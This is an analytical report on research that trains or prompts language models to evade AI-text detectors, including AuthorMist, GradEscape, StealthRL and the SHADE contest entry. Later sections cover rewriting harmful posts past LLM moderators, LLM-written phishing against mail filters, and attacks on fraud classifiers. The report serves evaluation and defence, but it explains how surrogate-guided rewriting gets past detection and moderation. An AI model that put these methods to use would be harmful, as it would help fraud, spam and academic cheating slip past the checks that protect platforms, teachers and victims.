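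RoBERTa tuning did not help against GPTZero, which went from 0.57 to 0.63, or against Sapling, which went from 0.75 to 0.76. At 0.57, GPTZero was already barely better than guessing on the untuned model's text, as was Winston at 0.53. There was little detection left to defeat, so GPTZero's result doesn't show that it was robust. Sapling's score had room to fall, but even tuning directly against Sapling only lowered it from 0.75 to 0.74. Because that direct attack failed, Sapling's results can't show much about transfer.

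Tuning against Winston lowered Winston's AUROC to 0.20, far worse than chance, but did little to help evade others. The median AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.78 across the five detectors and from 0.66 to 0.69 across the four commercial ones. Among the other detectors, only Originality's AUROC fell much, to 0.82.

Nicks and colleagues suggest as a general rule that the easier a detector is to fool, the less training against it helps against other detectors. Winston fits this rule, and so does a simple open detector that uses only the probability of a text. But the rule is based on a handful of models, and their plot of it leaves out DetectGPT as an outlier. The model tuned against DetectGPT had the lowest median AUROC of all, 0.53, although DetectGPT was fairly easy to fool.

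The paper also reports that RoBERTa tuning lowered the AUROC of commercial detectors by 0.15 on average, but the figures in the table give a drop of about 0.08. Originality accounts for all of that drop, because the small changes in the other three detectors cancel out. Only Originality could reliably detect the untuned model, so the evidence for transfer to a good commercial detector is limited to one product, which resembled the open detector used in training.

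A second, more realistic test of Originality used creative pieces that a chat model wrote, of the kind a teacher might set. Training reduced the detection rate at 1% false positives from 89% to 32% in the first two hours, and eventually to 23%. This is the paper's best evidence that the attack could matter in a classroom, because the test used longer texts, a detector that worked well before the attack and a realistic false-positive rate.

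### Rewriting what a stronger model wrote

In these experiments, the tuned model had to write the text itself. Llama 2 did not write very well even by 2023 standards, and a student who wants a good essay would rather get it from a leading chatbot. The student could still use a small model to reword that essay while keeping its content.

In *AuthorMist*, David and Gervais (2025) built a rewriter from a 3-billion-parameter model. They trained six versions, each against a different detector, and each version took 16 hours of computing time on high-end graphics cards. Four of the detectors were commercial services that they queried during training. They tested on 300 news summaries that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 had reworded.

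The paper's abstract gives evasion rates of 78.6% to 96.2% against individual detectors. Its results table gives higher rates, 92% to 100%, for each version tested against the detector it was trained to evade. The paper doesn't reconcile the two ranges. The figures below come from the results tables.

| Detector | Evasion rate before rewriting | Evasion rate after rewriting | AUROC before | AUROC after |
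|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 4% | 92% | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Originality | 0% | 94% | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Sapling | 2% | 98% | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| Winston | 33% | 100% | 0.95 | 0.39 |
| Hello SimpleAI (open) | 50% | 98% | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| OpenAI's RoBERTa (open) | 100% | 96% | 0.62 | 0.77 |

One of the six apparent successes is a failure, because OpenAI's detector let through every AI text before rewriting and only 96% afterwards. Its AUROC also rose. The paper's comparison with other rewriters obscures this by giving the average evasion rate of the unmodified texts as 4%, although the six figures in the table average 31.5%.

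The attack worked against GPTZero and Originality, but less completely than the 92% and 94% figures suggest. At an AUROC of 0.80, Originality still scored a rewritten AI text as more likely to be AI than a human text four times out of five. Most rewritten texts had dropped below its threshold but not to the level of human writing, so a lower threshold would have caught more of them while also producing more false positives. It is unclear how many more, because the paper gives no detection rate at 1% false positives. Moving the threshold would not fix Sapling or Winston, because their AUROCs fell below 0.5, which means they ranked human texts above rewritten AI texts more often than not.

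David and Gervais trained another rewriter on the same data but without the detectors' feedback. It got 82% of texts past GPTZero but only 18% past Originality. Training with feedback from the detector being attacked raised those rates to 92% and 94%, so the feedback helped far more against Originality than against GPTZero.

The version trained against Originality also evaded the other five detectors, at rates of 84% to 100%. The version trained against OpenAI's detector got 2% of texts past GPTZero, 2% past Sapling and none past Originality. In the earlier experiments by Nicks and colleagues, training against OpenAI's detector had cut Originality's AUROC by 0.30, but here the AUROC stayed at 1.00. Originality may have changed its detector in the meantime. The difference is probably also due to OpenAI's detector letting every text through at the start, which gave the model little to learn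 from.

These cross-detector figures don't come from a blind test, because the system generated several rewrites of each test text and used detector scores to choose among them. The paper doesn't make clear which detectors supplied those scores, so some of the "other" detectors may have helped select the texts that got past them.

It is also uncertain how well the rewrites kept the original meaning. David and Gervais used a program that converts each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists, and the median similarity was above 0.94 out of 1. However, a rewrite that changes a date or loses a "not" can still score highly because it is about the same subject. The researchers noticed occasional changes of meaning, especially in technical material, but they didn't have people rate the texts.

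A later study, *Detector-Evasive LLM Paraphrasing via Constrained Policy Optimization* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), reported less favourable results on MAGE, an academic detector that was not among the six AuthorMist was trained against. At MAGE's default threshold, 6% of AuthorMist's rewritten texts evaded detection, compared with 3% after ordinary paraphrasing. With the threshold set for 1% false positives, the rates were 32% and 28%. AuthorMist's specialised training therefore gained only three or four percentage points. In a token-by-token comparison of the texts, AuthorMist scored 0.81, below the 0.85 that Wang and colleagues required of their own system.

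That system shows what the requirement costs an attacker. Trained directly against MAGE with no condition on meaning, it had an evasion rate of 89.5% at the default threshold. With the condition, the rate was 72.5%. At 1% false positives the gap was much smaller, 99.5% against 95.7%, so an operator who keeps false alarms that low gets little help from the attacker's need to preserve meaning. (As the paper acknowledges, token-by-token similarity is not a complete test of meaning either.)

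Evading a detector can degrade a text's style as well as its meaning. *Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab* (2026) raised its model's evasion rate against a surrogate detector from 1.5% to 98.5%, but partly by simplifying the language, which could count against a student whose essay is supposed to sound sophisticated.

### A much smaller rewriter that uses gradients

A rewriter's size seems to matter less than how it is trained. *GradEscape* (2025) describes a rewriter with only 139 million parameters, less than a twentieth of AuthorMist's size. It is trained with gradients instead of reinforcement tuning. The gradients are calculated from the detector's internal parameters and show how a small change in the rewriter's output would change the score, so each training step can move directly towards a lower one. In reinforcement tuning, the model learns only how a finished text scored and has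 to find a lower score by trial and error.

Commercial detectors don't reveal their parameters, so the attacker queries one, trains a surrogate to imitate its outputs, and gets gradients from the surrogate. Like the copies in Vorobeychik and Li's theorem, the surrogate may be least accurate on unusual inputs, which are the kind a rewriter learns to produce.

The copies were good enough to be useful. In *GradEscape*'s tests on two commercial detectors, Sapling and Scribbr, the evasion rate ranged from 45% to 79% and averaged about 62%. Querying Sapling cost about $10 per dataset. DIPPER, a general-purpose paraphraser with 11 billion parameters, is about 80 times larger than GradEscape's model but had evasion rates of only 33% to 52% on the same detectors.

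DIPPER is a fairly weak attack, though. When Nicks and colleagues used it to paraphrase text, the AUROC of OpenAI's RoBERTa detector rose from 0.84 to 0.95, meaning the text became easier to detect. David and Gervais found something similar. OpenAI's detector missed all of their unmodified AI texts but only 26% of the versions paraphrased by DIPPER. A general paraphraser changes the wording without targeting a particular detector, and its changes can make the text easier to detect.

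GradEscape preserved meaning less consistently than DIPPER. GPT-4o, acting as judge, found serious changes of meaning in 7% to 33% of GradEscape's rewrites, depending on the dataset, compared with 11% to 14% of DIPPER's. At 33%, the evasion rate is a poor measure of how often the attack succeeds. If 60% of rewrites pass the detector and 33% have seriously changed meaning, the share that pass with their meaning intact could be anywhere from 27% to 60%, depending on how many of the altered texts pass. Language models are also imperfect judges. GPT-4 and human raters disagreed about whether Nicks and colleagues' tuning improved the writing or made it worse.

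*GradEscape* also proposes a defence in which a model rewrites every text before the detector scores it. This cut the evasion rate to below about 20%, presumably because the attack relies on precise wording that the rewrite changes. But the defence also rewrites human-written text, which can make it look more like AI text. On one dataset, the false-positive rate rose from 0.6% to 10%.

### The detectors have changed since

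Several of the commercial detectors in these studies have changed since they were tested. Nicks and colleagues attacked version 2.0 of Originality, which is now on version 5.0. According to the company's *API Documentation and Guide*, requests for several older models have gone to a newer system since August 2026, so nobody can simply repeat the experiment on those models. Scribbr has also changed its detector since the GradEscape tests. Anyone can still download and attack OpenAI's RoBERTa detector, but few institutions would now have a reason to rely on it.

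Newer detectors are better at catching plain AI text. In 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested recent versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality. The Decoder reported that the detectors caught plain AI text with near-perfect accuracy but missed up to one in five texts in which a model imitated a particular author's style. In scientific writing, they missed 24% to 29% of the imitations. Producing these imitations did not require tuning a model against a detector, so an attack that evades a current detector 20% of the time may be no better than careful prompting.

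Current detectors vary widely in how well they catch deliberately rewritten text. *Introducing Originality.ai 5.0 and 5.0 Max* covers a test on 420 texts from 14 "humanizers", tools that rewrite AI text to avoid detection. Originality 5.0 detected 90% of the texts, the more expensive 5.0 Max 92%, Pangram 4 83% and GPTZero 4o 36%. Originality, which sells the first two detectors, ran them on the texts itself and took its competitors' results from an earlier publication. The test included no human writing, so it didn't measure false positives.

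A test on existing humanizers doesn't show what would happen if someone tuned a new model against Originality 5.0 itself. *StealthRL*, a 2026 study of a 4-billion-parameter rewriter, and other recent work have looked at detectors that the model never trained against, which is a different problem. Originality still sells queries and returns percentages, the kind of access that made the earlier attacks possible. Scoring 10,000 passages of 100 words with 5.0 Max would cost about $1,000, ten times as much as with the standard version.

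## Tests on detectors the model never saw in training

Turnitin hides its results from students. This provides little protection if models trained to evade an open detector also evade Turnitin, but otherwise it stops most attackers.

Partial transfer can be good enough for one attacker and not for another. Suppose an unseen detector catches 10% of rewritten texts. A spammer still gets nine messages in ten through, but a student who hands in ten such essays has about a 65% chance of being flagged at least once, assuming the results are independent.

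### Why fooling one detector might fool another

The main explanation is that detectors trained on similar data rely on similar cues. Chatbots use certain words and sentence patterns unusually often, and a detector trained to tell their text from human text will pick up the most obvious ones. A model that learns to avoid them to get past the surrogate should therefore produce text that other detectors also rate as less AI-like.

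The effect is easy to calculate for two linear detectors. Call the surrogate's feature weights $w$ and the target's $v$. Among all changes of size $t$, the one that lowers the surrogate's score most points directly against $w$. It lowers the target's score by

$$t\,\frac{w\cdot v}{\|w\|}=t\,\|v\|\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two sets of weights. If the detectors weigh the features in the same proportions, $\theta$ is zero and the transfer is complete. At 60 degrees, the target's score falls half as far as it would in a direct attack of the same size. Beyond 90 degrees it rises, much as the RoBERTa detector's AUROC rose when Nicks and colleagues tuned a model against DetectGPT. Two unrelated sets of weights over thousands of features would be almost perpendicular, so substantial transfer needs a cause, and similar training data is the obvious candidate.

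Real detectors are rarely this simple, but if the explanation holds for them, detectors trained on different data should fail on different texts, even if they have the same architecture. Galat and Rizoiu (2026), in *UTS at ELOQUENT 2026 Voight-Kampff*, came close to testing this. They had Claude Opus 4.7 write in eleven styles and ran the texts through three detectors trained on one public dataset. They also had their own detector, which had the same architecture as two of the three but was trained on a different set of AI texts and some extra human ones.

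One style got past the three public-data detectors 93% of the time on average, but never got past the fourth. Another got past the fourth 85% of the time but the other three only 19% of the time. The three detectors with the same training data ranked the eleven styles in almost the same order, even though one had a different architecture. Training data therefore seems to matter more than architecture, at least for texts by one model on 20 topics.

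Transfer can also work better in one direction than the other. If one detector relies on cues A, B and C and another only on A, an attack on the first removes the second one's only cue, while an attack on the second leaves B and C in place. *MASH* (2026) reports that attacks on trained classifiers carried over to Binoculars, which judges a text by how predictable language models find it, but attacks on Binoculars did not carry over to the classifiers. This pattern isn't universal, since tuning against OpenAI's RoBERTa classifier had no effect on DetectGPT in experiments by Nicks and colleagues.

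### StealthRL and its two held-out detectors

The most striking figures for transfer come from *StealthRL*, by Ranganath and Ramesh. They trained a 4-billion-parameter rewriter on the scores of OpenAI's RoBERTa detector and Fast-DetectGPT, and kept two other detectors, MAGE and Binoculars, for the test. The rewriter then produced one version of each of 14,656 AI texts without querying any detector. The table gives detection rates at a false positive rate of 1%.

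| Detector | Used in training? | Original AI text | Plain paraphrase | StealthRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE | No | 84.3% | 72.0% | 8.9% |
| Binoculars | No | 36.7% | 15.8% | 0.2% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Yes | 38.8% | 14.8% | 0.2% |
| OpenAI's RoBERTa | Yes | 20.3% | 11.1% | 0.2% |

The evasion rate averaged 97.6% across the four detectors. But 55% of the AI texts evaded detection even before rewriting, because three of the four detectors missed most of them.

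Binoculars is also similar to a detector the rewriter had already trained against, Fast-DetectGPT, since both use the probabilities that language models give to a text. The result for Binoculars may not hold for a version built on a newer model. Ranganath and Ramesh ran it on two versions of GPT-2, a model from 2019, and the choice of underlying model can reverse the outcome of an attack. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, one kind of character edit raised Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC by 0.23 when the detector ran on GPT-2 and lowered it by 0.30 when it ran on another small model, GPT-Neo.

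MAGE is the only strong detector in the test, so its result matters most. Its detection rate fell by nearly nine-tenths, and two repeat runs gave almost the same figure. Its AUROC fell only from 0.98 to 0.89, so it still ranked most rewritten texts above most human ones. An operator who accepted 5% false positives would have caught 93% of the original texts but only 27% of the rewritten ones, which is still three times as many as at 1%. The rewriter was trained on texts from the same benchmark as the MAGE detector, so its training material was at least relevant to this test.

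StealthRL's rewriting damaged the texts badly. A language model judge gave its versions an average of 2.51 out of 5 for quality, against 3.78 for a plain paraphrase, and 2.64 against 4.06 for keeping the meaning. Another program estimated how likely it was that the original and the rewrite each followed from the other. The average was 0.316 for StealthRL and 0.967 for plain paraphrases. *StealthRL* calls the system a stress test for detectors and doesn't present it as equal to a good paraphraser.

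Some of the evasion may come from the damage to the text. StealthRL's texts were far harder for GPT-2 to predict than the originals, with a perplexity of 149 compared with 27. Detectors such as Binoculars treat predictable text as a sign of AI, so unpredictable text passes easily. A rival method that only swaps characters and needs no training cut MAGE's detection rate to 13.6%, though the judge rated its output even lower than StealthRL's.

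Binoculars ended up with an AUROC of 0.055. Reversing its scores would give 0.945, which by the formula of Sadasivan and colleagues requires a total variation distance of at least about 0.67 between the rewritten and human texts. The rewritten texts were therefore easy to tell from human writing, but their scores differed in the opposite direction from the one Binoculars flags.

### SHADE and a blind test

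In these experiments, the researchers who built the attack also chose the detectors. Since 2024, PAN, a workshop series on text forensics, has run a contest with the ELOQUENT lab in which attackers don't make that choice. PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026* (2026) describes how one group of teams builds detectors and another writes AI texts meant to get past them. The detectors run in a sandbox without outside contact, and the attackers cannot query them beforehand.

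*Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* (Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports on 24 detectors and ten sets of attacking texts from the 2025 round, each set written from summaries of 22 human originals. The two best attacks got through 62.5% and 60.9% of the time, averaged over the detectors. Neither team had trained a model to evade detection. Attempts to have a model pose as a human character got through 8% of the time.

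Results varied widely between detectors around those averages. Most did noticeably worse on the attackers' texts than on the rest of the test, but the winning detector, from a team led by Macko, stayed accurate. It missed an average of 1.8% of AI texts across all the test sets. The organisers also tried their own disguises on it, and only DIPPER, the general paraphraser, had any effect. The detector missed 42% of DIPPER's texts, but many of those were badly garbled.

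SHADE, the system in *Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab*, used that winning design as its surrogate. Tommasel and Rodriguez replaced the detector's 14-billion-parameter model with a much smaller one to save memory, and trained it on the 2025 contest's data. They then tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against this surrogate. They said they assumed that the 2026 detectors would exploit similar regularities in the text, in line with the shared-cue explanation.

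The tuned model got 65 of 66 texts past the surrogate (98.5%), compared with 1 (1.5%) for the untuned model, when each was allowed up to ten attempts per text and only the attempt with the best surrogate score was kept. On a single attempt, the tuned model got 39 of 66 through (59%), though with so few texts the true rate could plausibly be from 47% to 70%. Selecting by surrogate score also favours texts that exploit the surrogate's own mistakes, which another detector may not share.

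SHADE's two entries came sixth and seventh in the contest, which was presented in September 2026. Their official scores were 0.320 and 0.338, where lower is better for the attacker. The winner scored 0.144, the fifth-placed entry 0.308 and the tenth 0.926.

*Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab* describes these scores as measuring how closely an entry resembles the human source texts, so they are not evasion rates. It lists 2,580 comparisons for each entry. The result was "higher" in 70% of comparisons for the better SHADE entry and 74% for the other. If "higher" means that a detector gave the SHADE text a higher AI score than the human original, which would fit the ranking, the detectors usually still distinguished the two correctly.

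SHADE placed sixth, but all five entries above it came from Galat and Rizoiu, so it was the best attack from any other team. It missed fifth place by only 0.012. It is unclear how much training contributed to this result, because nobody entered the same model untrained. The tenth-placed entry is labelled "direct", which suggests ordinary AI text with little disguise. If so, SHADE scored much closer to the winner than to text that was barely disguised.

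Galat and Rizoiu did not train their models either. They prompted larger ones, mainly Claude Opus 4.7, to write in unusual styles. For the winning entry, they used a panel of eight detectors to choose among the results. Their fifth-placed entry used an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters. On this evidence, tuning a small model against one surrogate worked about as well as carefully prompting an open model nine times its size.

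Prompting also has limits, since one style doesn't work on every topic. The winning style got past Galat and Rizoiu's own detector 65% of the time and past the three public-data detectors at least 97% of the time, but their detector caught all 14 versions of an essay of music criticism. This matters to a student who can't choose the essay topic.

### What SHADE's texts looked like

SHADE's tuned model wrote texts averaging 374 words, down from 551. Its vocabulary became less varied, falling from 48 different words per 100 to 41, even though shorter texts normally repeat themselves less. The share of repeated three-word phrases rose from 4% to 11%. A standard readability score rose from 42 to 53 (higher is easier), though the estimated school grade barely moved, from 12.8 to 12.2. Sentences grew slightly, from an average of about 25 words to 27, so the gain in readability must come from simpler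 words.

Another version of the model, which came seventh, got past the surrogate 80% of the time with texts of normal length and even simpler language, so length was not essential to the evasion.

Changes like these may help against one detector but hurt against another. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026) describes a contest detector with 44 features, which its developers chose because they work in any genre. They include word and sentence counts, vocabulary variety and the share of words that occur only once, all of which changed markedly in SHADE's texts. The developers left out every feature tied to a particular AI model or genre because they had found in a related task that such features never appeared outside the material they came from. A surrogate that had learned to rely on such features would have predicted this detector's results poorly.

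### Why the two results differ

StealthRL seems to transfer almost completely and SHADE only in part, but the tests had little in common.

| | StealthRL | SHADE |
|---|---|---|
| Detectors used in training | Two, of different kinds | One |
| Unseen detectors | Two research detectors from 2024 | Detectors submitted to the 2026 contest |
| Who chose the detectors | The attack's developers | The contest's organisers and other teams |
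| Attacker's task | Rewrite an existing text | Write a new text to order |
| Reported result | Detection rates of 8.9% and 0.2% | Sixth and seventh place |

The number of training detectors probably explains part of the gap. Ranganath and Ramesh also tested a rewriter in the style of AuthorMist, trained against the RoBERTa detector alone. MAGE still caught 65% of its texts, not far below the 72% for plain paraphrases. But this rewriter also did much less damage to the texts, with a judged quality of 3.15 and an entailment score of 0.83. StealthRL's advantage could come from its second training detector or from the greater damage it does to the texts, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

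Training against a single good surrogate can be enough. Wang and colleagues trained their rewriter only against MAGE, and its evasion rates on detectors it had never seen were 92% for Binoculars, 91% for Fast-DetectGPT, 58% for RoBERTa and 36% for RADAR. The first two figures deserve less weight because Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT missed most of MAGE's unmodified AI texts in StealthRL's test. Even so, the results differ greatly from those with RoBERTa as the surrogate. The AuthorMist versions trained against Originality and against OpenAI's detector differed in the same way, probably because a model can't learn much about what better detectors pick up by training against a surrogate that misses most AI text.

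*Adversarial Paraphrasing* (2025) makes the boldest claim for transfer, calling its attack universal. In its tests, rewriting text with one detector as the guide lowered the detection rates of all the others. Ranganath and Ramesh tried the method with RoBERTa as the guide and a smaller search. It lowered MAGE's detection rate only to 67%, five points lower than a plain paraphrase did. An attack can therefore reduce detection by every detector and still be caught by a strong one most of the time.

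How researchers measure transfer also affects whether they find it. *Attacking Only Half the Data* tested DIPPER's paraphrases on nine detectors. All nine caught fewer AI texts at a fixed threshold, but AUROC rose for five of them, which by itself would suggest that the attack backfired. For Binoculars, AUROC rose by 0.08 while the detection rate fell from 74% to 68%. The two measures can diverge because the study paraphrased the human texts too, which made them look more like AI text. No single attack in the study harmed all nine detectors.

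Old or weak detectors inflate many of the results. *EASE* (2026) tested its attack on eight detectors beyond its main set. For text from one 8-billion-parameter model, the eight detectors' average detection rate at 1% false positives fell from 42.5% to 20.3%, roughly the same proportional drop as on the main set. For text from another model, the rate fell from 14.1% to 4.6%, but detectors that catch only one AI text in seven are of little use even before an attack. The PAN contest detectors were built for harder conditions. PAN had warned their builders to expect new models and unknown ways of disguising text, and had supplied training texts in which AI models imitated particular human authors.

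The choice of test may matter most, because even experienced attackers are bad at predicting their own success. Before Galat and Rizoiu found their winning style, their best method evaded their own detector 85% of the time. Judging by the names on the leaderboard, an entry based on that method came ninth. An entry named after a 2025 method, which the same detector had caught almost every time, came third. If the contest's winners could not tell from their own detector which of these would do better against detectors they had not seen, a surrogate score of 98.5% is weak evidence of success against any particular target.

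The contest is therefore a better guide than StealthRL's table for an attacker facing a modern detector that they cannot query. It suggests that the attack helps, but the attacker can't know in advance by how much. StealthRL's figures are more relevant to institutions that still rely on free research detectors.

### Commercial detectors

Few transfer tests cover the products that schools buy. Nicks and colleagues found clear transfer to only one good product, Originality, and none of the later tests described here included Turnitin.

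Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, found that GPTZero and Pangram often classified text from base models as human, but not text from the assistant versions of the same models. A base model is a language model that has not yet been trained to follow instructions and behave like an assistant. The researchers then lightly retrained base models to rewrite text, without using any detector's scores. This made text look more human to the detectors across two model families, with sizes from 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters. For a given level of evasion, it also preserved meaning better than the rival methods they tried.

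Xu and colleagues conclude that current detectors largely track traces of assistant training. Nearly all the AI text that people want to detect comes from assistants, so these traces would be the kind of shared cue that the explanation of transfer requires. If they are right, some attackers would not need a surrogate to find out which cues a hidden detector uses, because they could use a freely available model that never acquired those cues.

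## Experiments on moderation, phishing and fraud systems

While an essay only has to pass a detector and read well, a post advertising an illegal gambling site has to get past moderation and still bring in gamblers, so it fails if readers can't tell what it advertises. In *EvoHarmBench*, Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese technology company Alibaba tested moderation under both requirements. They collected 5,002 real posts, in Chinese, that had got past platforms' moderation until users reported them. The posts fall into five categories: pornography, abuse, spam, gambling and fraud, and adverts that draw users away to other sites.

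### Rewriting posts until they pass

The researchers sorted the posts into 229 groups of similar content. For each group, a language model drafted a rewriting strategy, applied it, checked which rewrites the moderator let through and revised the strategy, for 12 rounds. A rewrite counted as a success only if it passed the moderator and a language model judged that its harmful intent was still recognisable.

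The moderators were 13 language models instructed to block or allow one post at a time. The success rate averaged 80.3% against seven leading models and 91.2% against six much smaller open-weight ones. Among the leading models, it ranged from 73.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 88.8% for GLM 5.1. Abuse was the hardest category to disguise (62.5% against the leading models) and pornography the easiest (91.7%). Most of the gains came in the early rounds.

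Rewriting accounts for only some of these misses. The leading models missed 38.4% of the original posts, which is unsurprising because those posts had already got past a platform's own moderation. Rewriting raised the miss rate by about 42 points. In some groups, it accounted for nearly all the misses. In one group, the leading models caught every original advert for gambling platforms but missed 86% of the rewrites.

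The attacker had more help than a real user would get. It received both the moderator's verdict and a short written reason for each decision, and it could try about 13 versions of every post without having its account suspended. Jian and colleagues also measured each strategy on the same posts that had guided its revision, so the results don't show how well the strategies would work on new posts.

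None of the 13 moderators was a platform's live system. Their instructions for adverts were to let a post through when the evidence was thin, and the researchers did not measure how often the moderators blocked harmless posts. A stricter moderator might have stopped more rewrites but also blocked more harmless posts.

A language model judged whether the harmful intent had survived, so the researchers had people check 438 rewrites that had passed the classifier. People saw harmful intent in 84% of the rewrites the model had counted as successes (228 of 272) and in 77% of those it had rejected (128 of 166). The paper therefore calls its success rates a conservative lower bound.

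For the smaller moderators, the reported 91.2% must be too high if the human-checked sample is representative. Removing 16% of the successes lowers it to about 76%. Even if all the other rewrites had passed, adding back 77% of them would raise the figure only to 83%. For the leading models, the same calculation gives a range from about 67% to just over 82%, so the reported 80.3% is near the top of what the human check supports, though the success rate is still high.

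### A capable model instead of a trained one

In this attack, only the written strategies changed from round to round. The parameters of the rewriting model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, stayed fixed, so results like these don't require reinforcement tuning.

However, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp has hundreds of billions of parameters, and the results depended heavily on using that model. In an appendix, Jian and colleagues repeated the attack on Gemini 3.1 Pro with two other models in place of DeepSeek.

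| Rewriting model | Success rate against Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|
| None (original posts) | 37.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 73.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.3% |

GPT-5.5 did worse than no rewriting because it refused, issued a warning or wrote something harmless in 79.5% of cases. When it cooperated, about 60% of its rewrites succeeded.

Qwen3-32B generally complied with the requests, but its rewrites barely improved on the original posts. It also replaced DeepSeek as the judge of harmful intent, so a stricter judge may explain part of the difference between the two models. At 32 billion parameters, Qwen3-32B is more than three times the largest size this report counts as small. This suggests that an attacker would need to train a small model to match DeepSeek's results, but the benchmark doesn't test whether training would be enough.

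The rewrites also worked on moderators that the attacker had not queried. The researchers took 1,000 final rewrites aimed at each of GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and tested them on the other two models. Between 48.7% and 55.4% succeeded, which the paper describes as 66% to 73% of the original success rate. But the three models already missed 32% to 37% of the posts without rewriting. Counting only the improvement over that baseline, rewrites aimed at another model were about 40% to 50% as effective as those aimed at the moderator itself.

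Training the moderators on past posts helped little. Jian and colleagues fine-tuned three of the smaller models on 5,000 posts from a real moderation platform, half of them harmful. The attack's success rate fell from 92.2% to 89.1% against Qwen3-4B, barely changed against Qwen3-8B (from 91.2% to 91.4%), and rose from 90.6% to 92.5% against DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The training posts did not include rewrites from this attack, so a moderator trained on some of those might do better.

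### Phishing filters

Researchers know much less about whether a tuned model could get phishing emails past a working mail filter. In the systematic review *SoK* (2025, updated 2026), Chen, Wu and colleagues screened 10,400 records and found 56 core studies of phishing text written by language models. Most of the studies that generated such text used prompting, ranging from plain requests to automated systems that gather details about the victim.

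The review lists only five studies that changed the model itself, and several of them used the outdated GPT-2. The study closest to this attack repeatedly updated its model against a discriminator, a classifier inside the training system, to make the emails more realistic. No study in the review tuned a small model on the decisions of a mail provider's live filter, so the review gives no evidence on whether that would work.

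Chen and colleagues also ran ten phishing detectors on public collections of human-written and AI-written messages. Five came from academic research and five from industry, including SpamAssassin and Rspamd, two open-source filters that many mail servers use. They scored the detectors with a correlation coefficient that is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for guessing. Nine of the ten did worse on the AI-written messages. The best of them, SecureNet, fell from 0.78 to 0.53, and SpamAssassin fell from 0.45 to 0.31.

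It is hard to say how much of the fall is due to AI writing the messages, because the human and AI-written messages came from different collections. A detector may do worse on an unfamiliar collection regardless of who wrote the messages. The paper acknowledges this and includes two tests that keep more conditions the same.

In one test, three methods rewrote the same 1,600 phishing messages, and the detectors' results differed significantly between methods. In the other, six language models wrote phishing emails by the same procedure. SecureNet caught only 7.4% of DeepSeek's emails. A detector built with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, caught 87.8% of them, although its overall score of 0.20 suggests that it also blocked much legitimate mail. An attacker could therefore have evaded SecureNet with 92.6% of emails by choosing DeepSeek, without tuning any model.

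Mail providers can filter on more than an email's wording, such as which server sent it and how many other people received it. Chen and colleagues say that their benchmark doesn't measure how well defences work in deployment, partly because they had no access to such signals. They also point out that most studies check whether a phishing email looks plausible, while fewer measure whether anyone clicks, gives up a password or pays. An attacker who makes an email blander to get it past a filter might fool fewer people than with the original version, even if more copies get through.

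### Why fraud systems are harder to train against

A student who submits text to a detector controls every word of it, but a card thief controls only part of the data that a fraud classifier relies on. The thief chooses the amount and time of a payment but can't change, and usually can't see, what the cardholder bought last month or how much fraud the shop has had.

The answers are also less informative. The payer sees no score, and a payment that the classifier allows can still fail later, for example if a reviewer cancels it before the goods are sent. A model trained on the immediate answer therefore learns to repeat payments that later fail, but if the attacker waits for the final outcome, the classifier may have changed.

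An attacker can also lose a card each time a query fails. An attacker can buy 10,000 queries to a text detector, but sending that many to a fraud system would take thousands of stolen cards, or cards that still work after many attempts.

Fraud is easier than phishing in one way, because a fraudulent payment, unlike a phishing email, doesn't have to look natural to a person. Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) observe in *FRAUD-RLA* that human investigators see only the few most suspicious payments.

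### FRAUD-RLA

Lunghi and colleagues designed an attack that takes several of these limits into account. The attacker is a small decision policy rather than a language model. It is a neural network with at most about 140,000 parameters (a thousandth as many as GradEscape's rewriter), and it outputs numbers such as the payment amount. It improves through reinforcement learning, and its only feedback is whether each payment was blocked or allowed. The experiments vary which features it can set, which it can see but not change, and which are hidden from it.

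Earlier studies of attacks on banking systems assumed a more powerful attacker. Lunghi and colleagues describe two studies, from 2018 and 2020, that targeted BankSealer, a system for analysing online-banking fraud. In both, the fraudster has malware on the victim's device and can read past transactions. Getting this access is much harder than stealing a card, which limits how many victims such an attack could reach.

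The researchers tested the new attack against two fraud systems. One used a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and the other used a neural network. Each also had a rule that rejected payments with extreme values. For comparison, the researchers ran an imitation attack, which copies the statistics of genuine payments and, unlike the new attack, never learns from its failures. The imitation attack had the advantage of starting with at least 1,000 genuine payments, while the new attack started with none.

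The simulated payments dataset is the most informative of the three datasets because its features have clear meanings and the researchers could hide the customer's history, the payment terminal's history or both. The table gives average success rates on that dataset over the first 300 and the first 4,000 attempts.

| Hidden from the attacker | Random forest, first 300 | Random forest, first 4,000 | Random forest, imitation | Neural network, first 300 | Neural network, first 4,000 | Neural network, imitation |
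|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15% | 75% | 86% | 72% | 89% | 90% |
| Customer history | 32% | 74% | 66% | 79% | 92% | 75% |
| Terminal history | 12% | 53% | 57% | 64% | 91% | 60% |
| Both | 24% | 28% | 26% | 80% | 97% | 33% |

The last row is closest to a real card thief's position, and there the two systems performed very differently. The attacker learned almost nothing in 4,000 attempts against the random forest and finished only two points ahead of simple imitation. Against the neural network, it lost about 60 payments in the first 300 attempts and only about 60 more in the next 3,700.

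The two classifiers caught 82% and 81% of ordinary fraud, so a bank that compared them only on past fraud would have had no reason to prefer the one that resisted the attack.

The second dataset contains about 250,000 real card payments from 2013. When the attacker could set only a quarter of the features, its success rate over 4,000 attempts was 64% to 69% against the random forest and 96% against the neural network. These figures are harder to interpret because the data are anonymised, so the researchers had to choose the attacker's features at random and may have included some that no fraudster could change.

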